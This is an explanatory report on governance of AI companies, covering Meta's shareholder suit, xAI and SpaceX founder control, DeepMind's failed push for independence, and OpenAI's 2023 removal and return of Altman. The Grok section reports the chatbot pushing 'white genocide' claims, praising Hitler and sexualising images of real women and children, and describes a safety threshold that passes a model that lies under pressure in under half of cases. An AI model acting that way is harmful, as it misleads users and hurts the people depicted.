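Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue him through a derivative suit, which they bring against directors or executives on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company. Meta's shareholders brought such a suit in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They accused the directors of failing to stop Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg from running an illegal data-harvesting business that cost the company billions of dollars in fines and legal bills.

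They also accused the board of protecting Zuckerberg at the company's expense. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Claim of User Privacy Lapses for $190 Million* (2025) describes the allegation that directors agreed to have the company pay $5bn to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so that Zuckerberg would escape personal liability. If true, this would be a clear example of an agency problem, because the directors would have spent money belonging to all shareholders to benefit the man who elects them. The defendants denied every allegation.

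The trial opened in Delaware in July 2025 and ended on its second day with a settlement, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg testified. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the shareholders had sought $8bn and accepted $190m, about 2% of that. The directors' liability insurance paid the whole sum. Meta also agreed to policy changes, which Insurance Journal (2025) says include a code of conduct for directors and rules that make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems.

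Scott+Scott's *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, a statement by one of the law firms that brought the suit, claims that the case sent a "clear message" to powerful directors. The firm has an interest in saying so, and the settlement is a weak deterrent because it costs the defendants nothing personally. But according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), the case was the first to reach trial on a Caremark claim, which accuses directors of failing to oversee their company and is named after a 1996 Delaware ruling. Zuckerberg's votes could not block the suit, and he nearly had to answer questions under oath.

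### xAI's change of legal form

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023, while warning that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. He made xAI a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder explains that Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report on its public impact.

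xAI's status as a public benefit corporation lasted little more than a year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing a CNBC report, says state records show that xAI gave it up in May 2024. Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI at the time, and he later told a jury that OpenAI's leaders had stolen a nonprofit. The press noticed the change only in 2025. Nothing suggests that the change was illegal, but it shows that a public purpose does little to bind a company whose owner can remove it without telling the public.

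xAI then became part of a larger group. It bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX paid in its own shares, and The Next Web (2026) puts the values used in the deal at about $250bn for xAI and $1tn for SpaceX. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. In a sale between strangers, each side bargains over the price, but here SpaceX's other shareholders had to rely on Musk not to overpay for his own company.

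### What SpaceX's shareholders can do

SpaceX expected Musk to have about 82.4% of the votes after its public share sale, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in June 2026. His Class B shares have ten votes each, while the Class A shares offered to the public have one.

Musk's position is even more secure than Zuckerberg's because it doesn't depend only on having ten votes a share. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) notes that Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Musk could therefore let his stake fall well below one share in eleven and still choose most of the board, provided he kept a majority of the remaining Class B shares.

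Only Class B holders can dismiss Musk as chief executive or chairman. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several investment funds wrote that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself. In Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common", because boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive. Meta's board has that power, although Zuckerberg could replace any director who used it.

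SpaceX also limits the lawsuits and proposals that Meta's shareholders have used to challenge Zuckerberg. It moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas law lets it require a shareholder to own at least 3% of the company before bringing a derivative suit. At the group's February 2026 valuation of $1.25tn, 3% was worth $37.5bn. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must also have held 3% for six months. The pension plan of a small asset manager submitted the proposal for equal votes at Meta, which it could not have done at SpaceX.

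Other claims go to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration, which Meta used against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Shareholders cannot combine their claims in a class action. SpaceX also intends to use an exemption for "controlled companies" from the usual requirement that a majority of directors be independent. Meta meets that requirement. The best defence of SpaceX's terms is that investors can read them and decline to buy the shares, but people who never buy shares have no such choice about the risk that an accident with xAI's models could hurt them.

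### Grok's safety record

xAI's main product is Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions publicly on X. Three incidents attracted wide attention. In May 2025, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and promised to publish future prompts. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update, which had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok imitate extremist posts by users.

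Around the end of 2025, X users used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying customers, and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made.

xAI's own explanations of the first two incidents point to poor competence rather than dishonesty. A change to a public chatbot's instructions is easy to review in advance, and by xAI's account someone bypassed the review in May. The image scandal reflects more directly on the leaders' priorities, because other companies had already dealt with the same misuse, and because xAI's first response left the feature available to anyone who paid.

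xAI published a safety framework in August 2025, three months after a deadline it had set for itself. The framework has the merit of numerical limits. One of them allows xAI to release a model if it lies in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. A limit that a model can meet while lying 49% of the time offers little protection. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, only the following month.

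When Musk testified against OpenAI in April 2026, the company's lawyer asked what he knew about its "safety card". Musk answered, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that xAI issues equivalent documents, called "model cards". His answer suggests he may not follow such documents closely, but the lawyer had used an informal term and Musk was a hostile witness, so he may have been mocking the question. He had also testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. That reasoning would apply equally to xAI, which had dropped its public purpose two years earlier. According to Fortune (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands".

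xAI has also resisted disclosure that the law requires. In a case known as *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it is asking a federal appeals court to overturn a California law under which AI developers must publish information about their training data. Companies can have honest objections to such laws, including the protection of trade secrets, but if xAI wins, outsiders will know even less about its models.

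### What people who left xAI have said

By February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders had left. One of them, Igor Babuschkin, left on friendly terms in August 2025 and started an investment firm that supports AI safety research. In February 2026, other former employees anonymously told a technology news site that xAI had stopped doing serious safety work and that Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained because he regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship. Musk replied that safety was everyone's job rather than the task of a separate department, and attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to speed up the company's work.

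Anonymous remarks are much weaker evidence than the documents Frances Haugen copied at Facebook, because readers cannot check what the speakers saw or whether they left after a quarrel. Their account fits Grok's public record, but that record would also fit if xAI had wanted safeguards and built them badly.

The departures have also worried investors. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, asked the US markets regulator to examine whether the loss of staff had reduced the value of what SpaceX bought. The group owns no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors about the company.

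### The arguments over founder control

Founders defend dual-class shares as protection against impatient investors. Meta's board argues that the shares let managers concentrate on long-term success. Even the Council of Institutional Investors, a group that includes pension funds and has opposed unequal voting rights since 1985, accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value. An additional argument in AI is that a founder whom nobody can dismiss is free to hold back a dangerous model, while a chief executive who fears dismissal may release it to meet a sales target.

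But Zuckerberg is equally free to move quickly. In October 2025, Meta lost $214bn of its market value because its spending on AI alarmed investors, according to the shareholders who proposed equal votes. Investors with equal votes might have forced him to slow down, though to protect their returns rather than for safety. His reluctance in 2020 to slow the spread of viral posts also suggests that he has not always used his freedom to be cautious.

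Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel set out the best-known case against permanent founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it first sells shares, but argue that this advantage fades as the founder ages and the industry changes. The founder's incentive to give up control does not grow as the advantage fades. Suppose that giving every share an equal vote would raise the value of a $1.5tn company by 5%, or $75bn. A founder with 13.5% of the shares would gain about $10bn. If control is worth more than that to him, he will refuse, and the other shareholders will miss out on about $65bn.

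Their remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to extend them. The Council proposes seven years. SpaceX's arrangements have no such limit, and Meta's have been in place for the 14 years since it went public.

Research on company values gives each side some support. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, found in 2018 that companies with unequal voting rights had outperformed the market over the previous decade. This comparison cannot show whether the voting rules helped or whether successful technology founders were able to demand them. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that American dual-class companies were worth less when insiders had more votes, and worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the profits. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*,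 found that these companies start out with higher valuations than similar ones with equal votes, but lose the advantage within about a decade. Their result supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's case for a time limit more than a complete ban.

All three studies measure what shareholders gain or lose, so we cannot use them to judge whether founder control makes AI more dangerous for everyone else. Equal votes per share would let investors remove Zuckerberg and Musk, but at Meta in 2026 those investors voted two to one against even a report on the risks of the company's use of data for AI.

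## Google and DeepMind: a plan for independent oversight that failed

Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, who kept control of their companies, DeepMind's founders sold theirs and tried to make the buyer accept outside limits on how it used their work. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the laboratory in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Google bought it in 2014 for $600m, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*.

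### An ethics board that met once

The founders attached two safety conditions to the sale. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, describes them as a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check exactly what Google promised.

The New York Times reported in 2023 that the ethics board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk among its members. Andreas Kirsch, a former DeepMind scientist whose timeline appears in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, lists one informal meeting, after which Google effectively abandoned the board. In December 2015 Musk helped found OpenAI, which made him a competitor of the company he was meant to oversee. His conflict of interest was partly bad luck, but such conflicts were also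 hard to avoid, because an ethics board needs members who understand the technology, and many people who did either worked for Google or would soon compete with it.

### The attempt to leave Google

The founders then sought a legal separation. Mallaby spoke to Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He writes that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1bn towards making DeepMind independent. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

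DeepMind's founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Parmy Olson, who covered their talks with Google for The Wall Street Journal, describes a plan for a "global interest company" with independent trustees in her book *Supremacy* (2024). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the founders also considered a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use.

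In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. He said an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes the Journal's account of the call, which relies on unnamed "people familiar with the matter". The websites that repeated the Journal's story do not confirm it independently. Mallaby had a named source, Hassabis, who took part in the talks but also has an interest in how readers judge his role.

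### Why Google could refuse

Google's parent, Alphabet, owned all of DeepMind, so the founders could not separate without its consent, and they had little to offer in return. DeepMind lost about £477m (roughly $650m) in 2019, according to its accounts, and Alphabet wrote off a £1.1bn loan to it that year. At that rate, Hoffman's $1bn would have lasted about 18 months. DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so even an independent DeepMind would have needed Google as a customer. The founders could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave behind their software, computers and most of their colleagues.

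Google had also paid for DeepMind's research and wanted to use it. That research had already improved synthetic speech and features of Android phones, and independent trustees could have kept a more valuable discovery from Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023 and assigned the combined unit to build Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT.

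The 2014 conditions were weak because probably only the founders could have enforced them. To do so, they would have had to sue Google, which by then employed them, over a board that had met once. A contract that gave an outside trustee the right to sue or to take back the technology would have been harder to ignore.

Hassabis drew a different lesson, and Kirsch quotes him as saying that he decided to put the energy of the "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust" and that "Safety isn't about governance structures." That kind of trust depends on who holds the job. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title and became chairman (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*,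 2026).

### What the protest over Project Maven won

While DeepMind's founders negotiated in private, other Google employees protested and won a public restriction on the company. Google had agreed to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google let the contract expire. In June 2018 it also published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

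The pledge lasted more than six years, far longer than DeepMind's ethics board, but it did not stop Google from working for the Pentagon. In December 2022, Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9bn, which the principles allowed because they ruled out weapons but not military customers. This contradicts the claim in Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* that the protest deterred Google from further Pentagon deals until 2026. The protest also did not stop Maven, which other contractors took over. The US military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

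Staff pressure also ended an attempt to get outside advice. In March 2019 Google appointed an external council on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees petitioned to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council less than two weeks after announcing it and did not replace it.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

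Gebru and Mitchell jointly led Google's AI ethics research team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warned about the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google employees' names. She asked who had reviewed it and how they had reached their decision. She wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions.

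Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation, with immediate effect. She says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline. Google also objected to an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop working on its diversity programmes. But she had offered to discuss a departure, and Google chose the date without her, so "resignation" does not describe what happened well.

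Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had used a program to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and sex discrimination. Google's account and Mitchell's may both be true, since an employee who gathers evidence against her employer often breaks its rules on data. No court has tested Mitchell's or Gebru's account. Mitchell testified at a Senate hearing on AI in September 2024.

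More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised for the distrust her departure caused, and Google revised its procedures for reviewing papers and handling departures, but it didn't reinstate her or Mitchell. Unlike the Maven protest, which asked managers to give up a customer, this one asked them to admit they had wronged a critic and to let staff publish research that reflected badly on Google's products.

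### The end of the weapons pledge

Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to support national security. The current principles call for human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*.

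This is a reasonable argument for working with democratic armed forces, particularly if they would otherwise buy AI from a less careful company. But the old principles already allowed such work. The argument does not explain why Google needed to drop its promise not to build technology for surveillance that violates international norms. A democratic government should not want such surveillance anyway.

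Hassabis has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner (2026), a safety researcher who resigned over Google's next Pentagon contract, disputes this in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis may mean that his own values are the same, but he helped write the post that announced the new text of the principles.

### The Pentagon contract and the staff's response

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* relays a report that the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Google can object to a particular use, but on a classified network it may never learn of that use.

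About 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. They included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and other senior staff, AI Productivity's *600 Google Employees, Including Senior Leaders, Demand Pentagon AI Block* reports. Google signed anyway and said it was "proud" to support national security. Almost 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees had signed the 2018 petition, while the 600 were about 0.3% of a workforce that had grown to roughly 190,000.

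Several things had made protest riskier or less useful. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google said the employees had disrupted its offices. Jobs in the technology industry had also become less secure. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that 4,500 workers signed the petition in July 2026, more than seven times as many as had opposed the Pentagon contract. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* points out that employees who objected to military work could no longer escape it by moving to OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon, which had all signed comparable contracts. And Google's managers had seen from the government's treatment of Anthropic how a refusal could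 hurt the company.

Some DeepMind staff in London turned to a union. In an April vote among DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed seeking formal recognition. Google correctly replied that the workforce as a whole had not voted. The organisers want Google to restore the 2018 pledge, let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and create an independent ethics body similar to the one the founders thought they had secured in 2014.

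Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Britain's conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that in November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked a government committee to clear the way for a ballot. Even if the unions win, staff might not get a say over contracts, because British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Google's lawyers take the same position.

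Others resigned, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids and helped organise the union. After leaving in October 2026, she told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch, who had resigned earlier that month, published the same clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He says he challenged it in September through a protected disclosure, a type of report that the law protects people from retaliation for making, and that nothing changed.

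IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the lifetime ban from new contracts, though not from existing ones. The change came nine days after Liguori and Kirsch spoke publicly.

### Whether staff pressure can replace an overseer

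The best argument for relying on employees is that they are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that DeepMind has avoided layoffs for years and worries about losing researchers. Employees also see products before regulators do. In 2018 and October 2026, their protests changed company policy within months or even days, faster than most courts or legislatures could have acted.

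But Google could reverse whatever it conceded. It wrote the weapons pledge in 2018 and deleted it in 2025 without needing anyone's permission. A formal overseer would have a right to information and a veto that did not depend on how many people signed a letter. Employees also protest only about what they know and care about, and they are less likely to protest when they fear for their jobs. A dangerous test result known only to a small team might provoke no protest.

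### How Google says it supervises itself

Google says it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and acceptable-use policy. It also told Paul (2026) that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation (*Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Google has shown some restraint. In 2018, for example, it declined to sell general-purpose facial recognition while questions about misuse remained open.

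DeepMind has an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, and in 2024 it published a safety framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", such as the ability to give serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are approaching these levels, and the framework calls for stronger security and safeguards for models that reach them. This gives outsiders something more specific to check than a general promise to be careful. But Google's own staff run most of the tests, and its executives decide what to do about the results. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental.

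Hassabis now wants an outside body to have more power over AI companies. In July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that would examine the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. At first, companies would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

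## OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had a board that owed no duty to its investors and could dismiss the chief executive, whereas DeepMind's founders never obtained trustees who could overrule Google. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Much of the detail became public only in April and May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial and the people involved had to testify about it.

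### A board that answered to no investor

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. They capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit. In its contract with investors, OpenAI advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft was the largest investor, but it had no seat on the board and no vote.

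A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit board, and that directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who does not advance the mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, but few lawyers would dispute this part of his testimony.

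By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The outside directors were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the outside directors needed the vote of one insider.

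McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure when she joined in 2018, because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The outside directors had other jobs and learned about the company largely from Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise.

### What the directors had learned

The outside directors' worries went back at least a year. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. OpenAI's staff regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview, built on a model that developers could already use, and did not expect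 it to become famous. That is a fair reason for not asking the board to vote on the release, but it hardly explains why nobody sent the directors a message.

OpenAI and Microsoft had also set up a Deployment Safety Board, separate from the board of directors, to review risky models before release. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports Toner's testimony that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, she learned that Microsoft had released a version without the committee's approval. Microsoft was at least partly to blame for that lapse. Toner faulted Altman for not giving the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

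Another complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that his ownership was a temporary legal arrangement and that he earned nothing from it.

In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman objected because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company at the time, which may have been a reasonable concern. But Toner says he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

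The decisive change came when two of Altman's closest colleagues turned to the board, because the outside directors could not have removed him over the earlier complaints alone. Sutskever, who testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year, approached Toner and then gave the outside directors a 52-page memo. Much of its material, including screenshots and records of text messages, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman in the memo of "a consistent pattern of lying", and conceded that he had taken several of the incidents from Murati without checking them with the other people involved.

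Murati had put some of her complaints to Altman in writing in September 2022. She wrote of "constant panic around our projects, people, goals", and of his view that it did not matter how OpenAI reached $100m in revenue. This is better evidence than her later recollections because she wrote it long before she had a competing company or a lawsuit to consider. But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and chaotic management does not necessarily imply dishonesty.

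### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told him by video call the next day. In a public statement, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft's leaders heard the news moments before the public did. Toner has since said the directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

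Employees began threatening to resign, and over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's possible return. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had counted on Murati to reassure her colleagues, but she pressed them for a fuller justification. Toner told the court that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and feared that the company would fall apart.

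On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and announced that their decision to remove Altman stood. This time they said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly. "Sam this is very bad," she answered. He offered to walk away if that would help. Fortune (2026) reports that her reply inspired many memes during the trial.

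Later that Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and made clear that their colleagues could join them. More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter to the directors threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

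The directors gave way late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. As concessions, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

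### Why the formal power failed

The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but no way to keep the company running once they had done it.

Money was one reason. OpenAI's employees held units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. They could not sell these on a stock market, but the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of units from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, roughly three times its value early that year. If the company broke up, the sale would almost certainly collapse. The outside directors owned no units, so they did not share their staff's conflict of interest, but their decision threatened other people's savings and not their own.

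Microsoft's offer to hire all 750 employees who said they would resign made their threat believable. Ordinarily, people who threaten to resign together must each find another job, and most do not leave. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held rights to use its technology, so staff could have continued similar work there under the same leaders.

Once the letter began to circulate, even an employee who doubted Altman had reason to sign. Suppose she holds units worth $1m at the planned price. If her colleagues stay, she loses little by signing. If they leave, her units will be close to worthless even if she refuses to sign, and she will be left at an empty company. Each new signature makes a mass departure more likely, which gives the next person a stronger reason to sign.

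The directors offered staff very little to weigh against this. "Not consistently candid" could describe anything from forgetfulness to fraud. The day after the dismissal, OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices. The directors may have kept quiet for good reasons, since a detailed accusation could have led to a defamation suit and would have pointed to Murati and Sutskever as its sources. But by protecting the two executives, the directors gave up their most persuasive evidence. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had contributed to the decision.

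The staff letter can also count in Altman's favour, because the people who signed it worked with him. OpenAI's lawyers reminded the jury that the vast majority of staff wanted him back. But not everyone signed out of trust. According to a report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected even less attention to safety. Most employees had also never seen Sutskever's memo, so they could not judge whether its accusations were true.

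### What the WilmerHale review concluded

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the promised investigation. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, but not the evidence behind them.

According to the summary, the previous directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important partners, without making a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

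OpenAI's leaders treated the review's conclusion as an endorsement of Altman, and it does count against the rumours of financial misconduct that had spread in November. But the lawyers did not say that he had been candid. A board can have grounds to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, and a "breakdown of trust" can result from lies or unfounded suspicion. Taylor and Summers were also awkwardly placed to oversee the review, because they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

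The finding about product safety is harder to reconcile with Toner's testimony about safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected that Altman had misinformed them about the reviews, not that any particular model was dangerous. That would still be a safety problem, because the board could not rely on what it was told about safety.

On the day it published the summary, OpenAI returned Altman to its board and appointed three more directors. It also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

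### What witnesses said at the trial

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38m and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, and Microsoft of helping them. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made dishonesty towards the board central to his case, though it was not one of the legal claims. "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," he said of Altman in his closing argument, according to the broadcaster CNA.

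Nearly every important witness had something to gain or a reason for resentment:

| Witness | Role at OpenAI | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Co-founder, director until 2018 | Brought the suit; controls xAI, a competitor |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer until 2024 | Runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist until 2024, director until 2023 | Runs Safe Superintelligence, a competitor |
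| Shivon Zilis | Director, 2020 to 2023 | Works for Musk's company Neuralink; has four children with him |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors until 2023 | Lost their seats when Altman returned |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Defendant; Musk wanted the court to remove him |
| Bret Taylor | Chairman since 2023 | Leads the board that kept Altman |
| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI official | Works under Altman |

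Toner and McCauley had no competing company to promote, though Toner does have a public position on the subject. A week before the trial began, she argued in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that AI companies should have to disclose more about their models and safety tests.

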